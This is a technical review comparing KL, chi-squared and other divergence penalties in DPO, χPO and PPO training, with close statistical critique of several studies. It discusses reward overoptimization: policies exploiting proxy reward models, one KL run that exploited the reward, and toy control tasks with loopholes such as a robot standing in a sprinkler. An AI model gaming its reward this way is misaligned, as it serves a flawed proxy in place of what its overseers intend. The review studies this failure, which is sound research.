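If DPO gets three settings and a rival gets 15, the rival gains an average of 1.8 points from the extra trials alone. If each gets 24, their best scores are inflated equally on average, but the gap between two equally good methods still has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The inflation is smaller when settings share errors, as they do if every policy answers the same prompts. If half of the error variance is common to all 24 settings, the inflation in the best score falls from 3.9 points to 2.8.

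Measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 2 points takes about 625 prompts, and many evaluations use fewer. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses 224, and its 95% interval for one method is about ±6.5 points. With that much noise, the highest score among 24 equally good settings would be more than 6 points too high. The paper sensibly uses its sweep of 12 settings to show how much results vary rather than to choose the best setting.

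*PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a version of DPO for noisy preference labels, reports a sweep of 24 settings. Win rates against DPO average 59.3% and range from 52.9% to 64.4%, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Noise alone with that standard deviation would put the best of 24 settings about 5.6 points above the average, and the actual best is 5.1 points above it. Some settings probably do differ in quality, but the sweep can't establish that the top one is better than the rest. The paper's fixed default setting scored 58.3%, which is a safer estimate of what a new user would get.

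Retesting the chosen setting on new prompts removes the inflation from the choice of prompts, but not the inflation from a lucky training seed. A lucky seed produces a policy that really is better, but the same settings may not produce it again. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds corrects for this. Mahadik and colleagues used one training seed per setting. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe no separate set of prompts for choosing settings, so their best scores are probably a little high for every method. With an uncertainty of 0.8 points and 24 settings, the inflation on AlpacaEval would be at most about 1.6 points, which is too small to explain the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods but large enough to make the order within each group uncertain.

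### Tuning without a gold reward

Advocates of chi-squared can accept all of this and still object that the standard is unrealistic, because a developer training a real assistant has no gold reward to tune β with. Tuning β on proxy reward wouldn't work either. If training reaches its optimum, lowering β always raises proxy reward, so the developer would always choose the weakest penalty tried.

The loss on held-out preference pairs, another possible criterion for tuning direct preference methods, is a poor guide to the best setting. Mahadik and colleagues scored each chosen setting from 0 (the best in the grid) to 1 (the worst). The setting with the lowest held-out loss averaged 0.62 on conversational benchmarks and 0.50 on tests of fixed abilities. For the smallest model, it was the worst setting for conversation. Liao and colleagues also found similar training curves and validation results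 for settings with very different MT-Bench scores.

If developers are likely to miss the best β, a method that loses little when they miss it is safer, even if its peak is no higher. The four-response example gives a rough idea of the margin for error. When the proxy overrates the rare response, gold reward under reverse KL peaks at β = 0.56, and below β = 0.29 the policy is worse than the reference policy. For mixed chi-squared, the corresponding values are 0.14 and 0.058. A developer could therefore set β about 2.4 times too low under mixed chi-squared before training did net harm, compared with 1.9 times under reverse KL. This advantage is fairly small next to the thirtyfold range in the best β for DPO across Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments.

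Skeptics reply that developers can pay people to compare a checkpoint's answers with the starting model's. About 800 comparisons, a small fraction of the number that Stiennon and colleagues collected, are enough to detect a true win rate of 55% four times out of five. Developers also don't need to find the peak exactly, since Gao and colleagues' PPO curve is quite flat near the top. A developer could use a few rounds of ratings during a run to decide roughly when to stop.

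Short runs can also help identify good settings. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings in Mahadik and colleagues' experiments correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. Their rankings came from benchmarks, many of them scored by a language model acting as a judge. Two different judges ranked the settings almost identically for models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, with correlations of at least 0.90, but the correlation was −0.27 for the smallest model.

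These signals can only partly replace a gold reward. Two judges can agree because they share a bias, such as favoring long answers, and the reward model may share it too. A few hundred ratings will probably miss an exploit that appears on one prompt in a thousand. Good settings also often don't carry over to new data or a new model, so developers have to repeat the search each time.

The benefit of low sensitivity to β therefore depends on how far β still is from its best value after a developer has used all the ratings they can afford. An experiment with a gold model could measure this directly. The researchers would give each divergence the same small number of noisy comparisons, use a fixed rule to choose β and the checkpoint from those comparisons alone, and then measure the chosen policy's gold reward. Repeating this many times would give the average gold reward each penalty achieves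 when the developer can't see where gold reward peaks. If mixed chi-squared did better on this test but only tied with reverse KL after a full search, it would still be the better choice in practice.

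## Comparisons in offline preference training

Offline preference training methods such as DPO and χPO train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, with no feedback on the new responses it starts to produce. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts and found nearly equal win rates at the best settings and a very large gap at the worst.

They started from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model that had already learned to summarize, and trained it on about 93,000 comparisons. Both methods used the same learning rate and batch size. GPT-4o judged the model's summaries of 512 posts against the summaries in the dataset. The table gives the average win rate over three seeds, with its standard error.

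| β | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

### A tie at the peak and a gap elsewhere

Both methods did best at β = 0.05 after one epoch. χPO led by 0.7 points there, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so the two methods are tied at their best setting. Across these six settings, χPO was far less sensitive to β and the number of epochs. Its win rate never fell below 48%, while DPO's fell to 0.5%, so almost every summary DPO wrote at that setting lost.

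The table may understate DPO's best score because it includes only the last checkpoint of each run. Huang and colleagues also scored checkpoints every 250 steps over two epochs. DPO peaked at around half an epoch, with a lot of variation between seeds, and then declined. χPO kept improving and levelled off during the second epoch. A developer who stopped DPO early would avoid most of that decline.

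The search over β was also very small. Raising β from 0.005 to 0.05 improved DPO by 41 points at one epoch. Since 0.05 was the highest value tried, DPO's best β could well be higher. Tang and colleagues' summarization policies did best at a β of 0.1 or more under every loss. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over "two orders of magnitude" of β, but the two values in the table are only one order apart.

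At the same β, χPO also ended with a much lower KL from the reference policy than DPO. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that chi-squared is a stronger and better regularizer. But a DPO run with a higher β would also have a lower KL, and might have kept its win rate just as well. They plotted KL against training steps but didn't plot win rate against KL, so their results don't show whether chi-squared is a better penalty or just a stronger one.

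### Most of the runs used a weaker divergence

Huang and colleagues found that large ratios could make training with χPO's u + log u unstable, so in practice they used u^a + γ log u and limited the size of the first term. They tried values of 1/4 and 1 for a, and 0.1 and 1 for γ. Setting a = 1 gives chi-squared, and a = 1/4 gives a divergence between reverse KL and chi-squared. Their final settings list exponents of 1.25 and 2.00, which match the search only if they stand for 1 + a. If so, only the two-epoch run at β = 0.05 used chi-squared itself.

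This loss acts on each response like a reverse KL penalty with coefficient β·(a·u^a + γ), by the earlier argument about effective coefficients. The table shows this coefficient divided by β for comparison with DPO.

| Setting | Where they used it | u = 0.01 | u = 1 | u = 100 | u = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1/4, γ = 1 | β = 0.05, one epoch | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.79 | 3.5 |
| a = 1, γ = 1 | β = 0.05, two epochs | 1.01 | 2 | 101 | 10,001 |
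| a = 1/4, γ = 0.1 | β = 0.05, four epochs, and every run at β = 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 2.6 |

In four of the six comparisons, χPO's penalty was weaker than DPO's for responses whose probability had risen less than about 170-fold, and stronger only above that. This is some evidence against the idea that χPO did better only because its penalty was stronger for all responses. It also means that most of the evidence for the chi-squared penalty comes from a milder variant of it.

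Only χPO got this extra search. With up to four settings per comparison against one for DPO, luck alone would add about one standard error, or roughly 2 points, to χPO's score. That could explain the small lead at the peak but not the larger gaps. The search is a bigger problem for the claim about sensitivity. At β = 0.05, χPO used a different setting for each training length, so those three results don't show that any one setting holds up as training gets longer. A developer who can't find the best β will also have trouble finding the best a and γ. The runs at β = 0.005 are better evidence because they all used the same setting.

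Those runs also put DPO at a particular disadvantage. Suppose people prefer one summary to another 80% of the time. At β = 0.005, minimizing DPO's loss widens the difference between the two summaries' log-ratios until it reaches 277 nats. If the reference policy gives the preferred summary a probability of e⁻⁶⁰, its log-ratio can't rise above 60, so the rest of the difference has to come from making the rejected summary less likely. With the setting used in those runs, χPO reaches its target when the preferred summary's log-ratio rises by about 22.

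DPO needs a comparable gap, about 28 nats, at β = 0.05. By this rough conversion, χPO at β = 0.005 should be compared with DPO at β = 0.05.

| Epochs | χPO at β = 0.005 | DPO at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| 4 | 51.6 | 38.0 |

DPO is ahead after one epoch, and χPO is well ahead after four. The very large gaps at equal β mostly disappear, but χPO still degrades much less with long training.

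### Three losses across seven KL budgets

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports results against drift, which the χPO experiment does not. It compares DPO with IPO and SLiC, all of which use reverse KL, on the same Reddit task, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. SLiC applies a penalty only when β times the gap between the two log-ratios is below 1, whereas IPO's squared loss pulls that product towards 1 from either side. Models were trained with each loss at seven values of β to allow different amounts of drift, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

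Win rate rose and then fell as KL increased under all three losses. The amount of decline varied:

- DPO and SLiC performed similarly, and both declined clearly at high KL.
- IPO declined less and reached a lower KL at the same β. At 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline.
- The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest under every loss and began to decline almost immediately.

The larger models' curves lie well above the smallest model's, but the differences between losses are much less clear, and the paper doesn't claim a higher peak for IPO. IPO's smaller decline could partly reflect its lower KL, since a run that stays closer to the reference model has less opportunity to decline. The fitted curves don't help much with this question either, because a quadratic in the square root of KL fits about as well as Gao and colleagues' PPO formula.

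Runs with weak penalties usually did best after only a quarter of an epoch and then got worse, which matters for the χPO comparison. At β = 0.005, Huang and colleagues' first published result for DPO comes after a full epoch, when the policy was probably far past its peak. The 14.7% therefore shows what a developer would get by training for an epoch without evaluating the policy along the way, but it is much weaker evidence about the best policy DPO could reach at that β.

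### Why a new divergence may not fix the offline loss

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also gives a reason for overoptimization that doesn't depend on which divergence the loss uses. Suppose there are three possible responses and two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimizes the DPO loss. So does a policy that always gives the third response, which appears in neither comparison. The loss depends only on the gap between the first two responses, and both policies make that gap zero.

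The χPO loss has the same problem because it also depends only on the two responses in each pair, and equal ratios give a gap of zero under any f-divergence. When training has made both responses much less likely, u is close to zero and u + log u nearly equals log u, so the χPO and DPO losses nearly coincide. The χPO loss alone therefore offers no special protection once probability has moved to responses outside the data.

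χPO might still be less likely to get there. Its gradient weights each response's log-probability by 1 + u, while DPO weights both responses equally. Once the preferred response has the higher ratio, χPO puts more of its effort into making that response likelier and less into suppressing the rejected one. This would help to keep probability on responses in the data, but none of these studies tests that explanation directly.

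In a small test that used sequences of actions instead of text, DPO, IPO and SLiC all lowered the probability of the sequences in the data and moved substantial probability to sequences outside it. The test used one preference pair and a small recurrent network, so it shows that this failure can occur without a large language model, but not how common it is in large language models.

### Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the divergences between

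Wang and colleagues compared reverse KL with forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and three α-divergences, a family that runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. They left out pure chi-squared, which doesn't work in a DPO-style loss.

In their largest comparison, they trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They measured accuracy on preference pairs and several kinds of diversity. Higher entropy means more varied responses, and lower self-BLEU means that responses to the same prompt share fewer phrases.

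| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. In that case, reverse KL beat Jensen–Shannon by one pair, and each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. Forward KL's 13-point deficit is too large to attribute to the choice of test pairs. It also agrees with Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that forward KL did worse than DPO on mathematics.

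Accuracy on preference pairs is a poor guide to the quality of a policy's responses, though. In the scaling study of DPO, IPO and SLiC, accuracy had no clear relationship with win rate among models of the same size. In Wang and colleagues' results, Jensen–Shannon had slightly lower accuracy than reverse KL but beat it when GPT-4 judged answers to MT-Bench questions. Jensen–Shannon also beat the α-divergence, which did slightly better than forward KL.

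These comparisons don't tune β separately for each divergence. At the same β, forward KL restrains the policy more than reverse KL does, and Jensen–Shannon restrains it less, as the earlier table of implied preferences showed. Forward KL's low accuracy and high diversity could both come from a policy that learned less. It would take a sweep over β to find out whether reverse KL could match that diversity at the same accuracy.

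Wang and colleagues also plotted reward against divergence for GPT-2 Large trained to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. They ran DPO at β = 0.1 with each type of divergence and PPO at four penalty coefficients. DPO achieved higher reward at a given level of divergence. This experiment mainly compares training methods. PPO was optimizing the same reward used to score the results, so it had no faulty proxy to exploit, and DPO could beat it only because PPO fell short of its optimum.

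Part of the shortfall came from how PPO applied the penalty. For every divergence except reverse KL, PPO did better when the penalty was a separate term in the loss than when it was subtracted from the reward. The forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties fluctuated more than the reverse KL penalty, which made it harder for PPO to estimate the expected reward.

The closest thing to a sensitivity test measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration worsened during training at β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, but less so with a stronger penalty. This happened under every divergence, so it gives little reason to prefer one to another.

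### An outside test of χPO

Some later work takes χPO's advantage as given. *SquareχPO* (2025), for example, adapts χPO to corrupted labels and to private preference data, and cites χPO's guarantees as the reason for building on it. Pipano and colleagues instead trained χPO and DPO as baselines for their own loss, SquaredPO, and had no obvious reason to favour either baseline.

They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the Reddit summaries for four epochs with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 512 posts before and after training. They used standard DPO settings, including β = 0.01, and tuned nothing for SquaredPO.

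| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

The results show the same pattern as Huang and colleagues' experiment, this time in a different and larger model. The methods score about the same after one epoch, then DPO gets much worse while χPO loses about 3 points. After one epoch, they also score about the same on general tests, with 29.2% to 29.6% on AlpacaEval and 7.90 to 7.93 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

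The peak comparison is weak, however, because no method beat the starting model by more than 2 points. The starting model had already been through preference training and may have had little to learn from this dataset. The experiment can detect harm from overtraining, but it leaves almost no room for the methods' peaks to differ. It also used a single β, so a stronger DPO penalty might have prevented the decline.

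SquaredPO's results suggest that the damage can also be limited without preventing large increases in probability. Its loss multiplies each response's log-ratio by β/u, so the penalty gets stronger as a response becomes less likely. For a pair where people prefer one summary 80% of the time, SquaredPO can reach its target by making the rejected summary about 38 times less likely, while DPO at the same β needs the two log-ratios to differ by 139 nats. SquaredPO therefore penalizes decreases far more heavily, whereas chi-squared penalizes increases more.

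Preferred summaries often became less likely in this experiment. Of those whose probability fell in DPO's first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. If this loss of probability caused much of DPO's decline in performance, a penalty aimed at exploited rewards would address only part of the problem. SquaredPO led χPO by 2.7 points after four epochs, which fits this explanation, but this is only one comparison between untuned methods.

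Pipano and colleagues also propose a test: a divergence should resist such decreases if its function f reaches its minimum at u = 1 or above. Reverse KL, written as u log u, fails because its minimum is at about 0.37, and the mixed chi-squared function behind χPO fails because its minimum is at about 0.57. But u log u − u + 1 defines the same divergence as u log u and gives the same DPO loss, and its minimum is at 1. The test therefore depends on how f is written, so passing it can't by itself explain SquaredPO's stability.

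### The offline studies side by side

None of the studies below plots results for chi-squared and reverse KL on the same drift axis. In the two that include χPO, it performs about as well as reverse KL near the peak and much better when training runs too long.

| Study | Divergences | Search size | Drift axis | Seeds | Peak result | Sensitivity result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Reverse KL; mixed chi-squared and a weaker relative | Two β values and three training lengths, plus up to four extra settings for χPO | KL against training steps only | 3 (2 for KL) | Tie: χPO 56.5%, DPO 55.8% | Lowest win rate: χPO 48.0%, DPO 0.5% |
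| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Reverse KL, under three losses | Seven β values at three model sizes, with checkpoints during training | Square root of KL | None given in the main text | DPO and SLiC similar; no higher peak claimed for IPO | IPO declines least |
| Wang and colleagues | Reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon, three α-divergences | One β for DPO on film reviews; three for calibration | Divergence, for DPO against PPO; entropy, between divergences | None given in the main text | Reverse KL best on accuracy by a hair; Jensen–Shannon better on MT-Bench | Calibration worsens with training under every divergence |
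| Pipano and colleagues | Reverse KL, mixed chi-squared, (log u)²/2 | One β value and three training lengths | None | 10 for head-to-head and AlpacaEval results | Tie: DPO 51.8%, χPO 51.2%, SquaredPO 51.0% | After four epochs: SquaredPO 51.0%, χPO 48.3%, DPO 34.7% |

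## Comparisons in reinforcement learning against a reward model

In reinforcement learning, unlike offline training, the reward model scores every new response, so the policy can find and exploit the reward model's errors by trial. Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in this setting, using one language model and four simulated control problems.

The language model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model already trained to follow instructions. It was then trained with PPO against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model measured gold reward on held-out prompts. Both penalties were tested at the same nine coefficients, with five seeds per coefficient. The table gives the median gold reward and the standard deviation across seeds. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16.

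| Coefficient | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

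### One failed run

With each penalty at its best coefficient, chi-squared reached a median of 16.94 and KL reached 16.81. Given the spread across five seeds, the difference between the medians has a standard error of about 0.15, so the peaks are tied. The spread differs more visibly, at 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the best policies' answers with the starting policy's. The median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared (range 52.0% to 54.0%) and 51.5% for KL (range 11.9% to 53.8%). They report that one KL run had exploited the reward. That run alone lowers the average KL win rate by about 8 points. Without it, the KL median would be between 51.5% and 52.6%, and the best KL run is about level with the best chi-squared run. So most of the gap comes from one seed in five. That seed could be bad luck, or KL could fail fairly often at this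 coefficient, but five runs are too few to determine which.

The gold reward barely reflects this failure. If five scores have a standard deviation of 0.27, none of them can be more than about 0.54 from their average. The failed run must therefore have had a gold reward of at least 16.0, which is close to the starting policy's score and far above the roughly 9 of the unpenalized runs. Assuming that both figures describe the same five runs, the policy had learned answers that GPT-4o-mini rejected but the gold model scored as nearly acceptable. This is plausible because Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could exploit the gold reward too, and so chose not to train a policy on it.

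A stronger argument for chi-squared is that it is less sensitive to the choice of coefficient, β. It beat the starting policy at five coefficients, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. The shape of the penalties explains some of this. Cutting β tenfold can multiply the largest log-ratio by ten under reverse KL. Under chi-squared, it multiplies the largest ratio by about ten, which adds only 2.3 to the log-ratio. Someone searching over powers of ten therefore has more room for error with chi-squared.

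KL also does much worse one grid step below its best coefficient, with a median of only 12.73 at 0.008. The grid's steps are roughly threefold, so a value such as 0.04 might have kept most of the gain without the failed run. At 0.08 the KL runs agree closely, but they gain just 0.15 over the starting policy, compared with 0.57 for chi-squared at its best. On this grid, a developer who needed every run to succeed would have done better with chi-squared.

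Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how far these policies drifted from the reference policy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether chi-squared leads to higher gold reward at the same distance.

### Penalizing actions or visited states

The other half of their proposal concerns what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares action distributions, meaning the choices that two policies make in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to compare occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy ends up in each situation. For a state s and an action a, the occupancy measure is

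μ(s, a) = (1 − γ)·E[Σ γᵗ·1(the policy is in s and does a at step t)],

where the sum runs over steps and γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight.

A small change in an agent's action probabilities can greatly change how long it spends in each state. Suppose an agent leaves a good state with probability 1% at each step, and training raises this to 2%. The reverse KL between the two action distributions is only 0.004 nats, but the average stay falls from 100 steps to 50. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar case in their proof. With a longer horizon and a rarer exit, they make the divergence between action distributions arbitrarily small, while the discounted time in the good state still falls by about a third. They prove that for any penalty based on an f-divergence between action distributions, however it is rescaled, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized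 objective but lowers the true reward.

Nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the trained policy's visits from the base policy's. The classifier's output estimates the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures, and the algorithm converts this into a penalty subtracted from the reward. The chi-squared penalty uses the exponential of that output, which can become extremely large. They therefore cap the penalty, and they drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence. Training crashed without the cap, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed little. In the most extreme states, the chi-squared penalty they used is smaller than the one the formula gives.

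The four control problems each have a proxy with an obvious loophole.

- **Traffic.** The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. A car that stops on the on-ramp lets highway traffic flow freely and strands everyone behind it.
- **Pandemic.** The proxy for lockdown policy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- **Glucose.** The proxy for insulin treatment puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
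- **Gridworld.** A robot should water tomatoes, but it also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato looks watered.

The next table lists the median true reward at the best coefficient in the paper's full results. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
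| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.3 | 9.07 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.62 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |

In the glucose problem, penalizing states and actions instead of actions alone improved the result by 27 under chi-squared and 25 under KL. Switching the divergence while still penalizing states and actions changed the result by 1.4. In the glucose and pandemic problems, penalties on actions did no better than the base policy, within noise, and KL on states gave the best pandemic result. The traffic results are less clear, since every penalty prevented the disaster and chi-squared on states alone barely beat the base policy.

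The gridworld is the exception, with chi-squared well ahead of KL once the penalty covers visited states. The paper's summary table overstates the gap because it lists 7.07 and 6.86 for KL, while the full results include 7.62 and 7.32 at a lower coefficient. Against those higher figures, chi-squared still leads by about 1.5 or more.

In single-turn chat, a penalty on the occupancy ratio is identical to a penalty on π/π_ref for any f-divergence. The developer's data supply the prompt, the policy writes one response, and the episode ends. Both policies face each prompt equally often, so the prompt's probability cancels from the occupancy ratio and leaves π/π_ref. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two penalties also agree for KL when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Their proof doesn't extend to chi-squared, and summing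 chi-squared over tokens isn't the same as computing it for the whole response.

A penalty on states and a penalty on actions can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, as Laidlaw and colleagues expect, but this depends largely on what counts as a state. If the state is the complete transcript, the environment's replies are equally likely under both policies given what came before, so they cancel and KL is again a sum over actions. But many transcripts can leave a database with the same contents, so a penalty on the contents would measure something that a penalty on individual actions does not.

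### What the KL loss term really penalizes

The language-model comparison has a possible confound in its implementation. Laidlaw and colleagues' appendix gives the terms they added to the PPO loss for each sampled response. With u for π/π_ref, they are

- KL: log u + 1/u − 1
- chi-squared: u + 1/u − 2

each multiplied by the coefficient. The first is the k3 estimator, which averages to the reverse KL, and the second averages to the chi-squared divergence (without the factor of one half). The appendix calls them equivalent in expectation to the correct divergences, which is right for their values.

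Training uses their gradients, though, and these differ. When the policy changes, its reverse KL changes because each response's log-ratio changes and because the policy gives that response more or less often. Differentiating a loss on responses that have already been sampled captures only the change in log-ratios. Let g be the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the model's parameters.

1. The reference policy is fixed, so the gradient of log u is g, the gradient of u is u·g, and the gradient of 1/u is −g/u.
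2. The gradient of the KL term is therefore g − g/u.
3. Averaged over the trained policy's own responses, g is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1.
4. Dividing by u turns an average under π into an average under π_ref. The average of −g/u is thus the average of −g under π_ref, which is the gradient of E[log(π_ref/π)] under π_ref. That is forward KL.

The same steps apply to the chi-squared term, whose gradient is u·g − g/u. The average of u·g is the gradient of ½·Σ π²/π_ref, which is chi-squared with the factor of one half. The average of −g/u is again the gradient of forward KL. If the training code differentiates these terms as the appendix writes them, the experiment compared forward KL with forward KL plus chi-squared, and neither arm used reverse KL.

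Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove the result for the KL term. They call KL(π_ref‖π) the "reverse" divergence, while this report calls it forward. They also explain why the restraint is accidental. If the correction 1/u − 1 is multiplied by any constant c, the estimate of reverse KL is still right on average, but the expected gradient is c times that of forward KL, so at c = 0 there is no restraint. In a test with 100 possible responses, training with this loss converged to the forward KL optimum, not the reverse KL one. Zhang and Ba derive the same gradient, and *A Comedy of Estimators* finds it at the level of single tokens.

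The difference could matter a lot for overoptimization, because forward KL only weakly restrains rare responses with inflated scores. The table gives an idea of the size by comparing the optimal policies at a reverse KL of 1.75 nats in the earlier invented example, which has three responses, one of them rare and overrated.

| Penalty in effect | Share of overrated response | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
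| Reverse KL | 17.5% | 0.45 |
| Forward KL | 34.4% | −0.22 |
| Chi-squared plus forward KL | 2.6% | 0.85 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 2.1% | 0.86 |

Adding forward KL to chi-squared does almost no harm here, but replacing reverse KL with forward KL lowers the baseline's best gold reward over all choices of β from 0.49 to 0.16. In an example like this, the implementation would put only the KL arm at a disadvantage, and a well-tuned reverse KL penalty could have done better than the published figures indicate.

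That argument relies on an example that suits chi-squared, and the effect may be smaller in practice because all these divergences behave alike near the reference policy. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with both the k3 loss and a correct reverse KL gradient, and got similar curves of reward against KL. They attributed this to low drift. The results differed when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the two models start far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced reverse KL, while the k3 loss made little progress. Overoptimization also tends to happen far from the reference policy, but without drift figures for Laidlaw and colleagues' runs, it is hard to know which of these two cases they resemble.

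PPO usually makes several updates on each batch, and after the first update the responses no longer come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that this biases even k2, whose gradient is correct on fresh samples. Many training libraries also compute the penalty token by token. Tang and Munos show that the k3 loss then sums next-token forward KL gradients over contexts the trained policy generated, and that this sum isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

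A noisy gradient is another possible cause of the failed run, because 1/u can be huge. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and gradient spikes with k3 in a different kind of language model, and recommends k2. *A Comedy of Estimators*, however, found that training was stable with k3 in the loss. The KL and chi-squared terms used by Laidlaw and colleagues both contain 1/u, so this noise can't by itself explain why a KL run failed and no chi-squared run did.

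The control experiments with occupancy measures avoid the problem because they subtract the estimated log-ratio from the reward, which gives the correct reverse KL gradient if the classifier is accurate. In those experiments, chi-squared has a large lead only in the gridworld. The same approach works for language models. Subtracting β·log u from the reward, and holding it constant during differentiation, gives the reverse KL gradient, and subtracting β·u instead gives the chi-squared gradient. Repeating the sweep this way, with a finer grid and more seeds, would show how much of the gap is due to the divergence.

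### Comparisons on tasks with checkable answers

Other recent reinforcement learning experiments mostly reward answers that a program can check, so they measure accuracy, exploration or diversity rather than overoptimization.

*A Comedy of Estimators* directly compares a true reverse KL penalty in the reward with the k3 loss, which acts like forward KL on each token. At β = 0.05, the true penalty gave Qwen2.5-7B relative gains over the k3 loss of 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. Accuracy fell as β rose, so whichever penalty is weaker at the same β has an advantage, and the study doesn't compare the two at equal drift. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Laidlaw and colleagues' baseline, because a nominal KL penalty can perform noticeably worse than a true one.

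*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that forward KL outperformed reverse KL by a significant margin. The penalty is meant to keep training from discarding unlikely tokens that may be worth exploring. It pulls the policy towards a distribution derived from the current policy by a rule of thumb, rather than towards a fixed reference policy. Reverse KL forces the policy to imitate that rough target closely, while forward KL mainly stops it from abandoning tokens that are plausible under the target. This is a good reason to prefer forward KL for exploration, but not for guarding against inflated scores.

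*APO* (Wang, 2025) tested α-divergences by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. The method scores eight answers to each prompt, builds a target that favours the better ones, and moves the policy towards it. Versions with a fixed α, two adaptive schedules and a forward KL loss all performed about as well as GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Values of α below about 0.3, towards the reverse KL end, made the policy collapse onto a few answers without a clear gain in reward. However, α applies to the distance between the policy and the target, and the anchor is the policy from the previous step, so neither limits total drift from the model before training.

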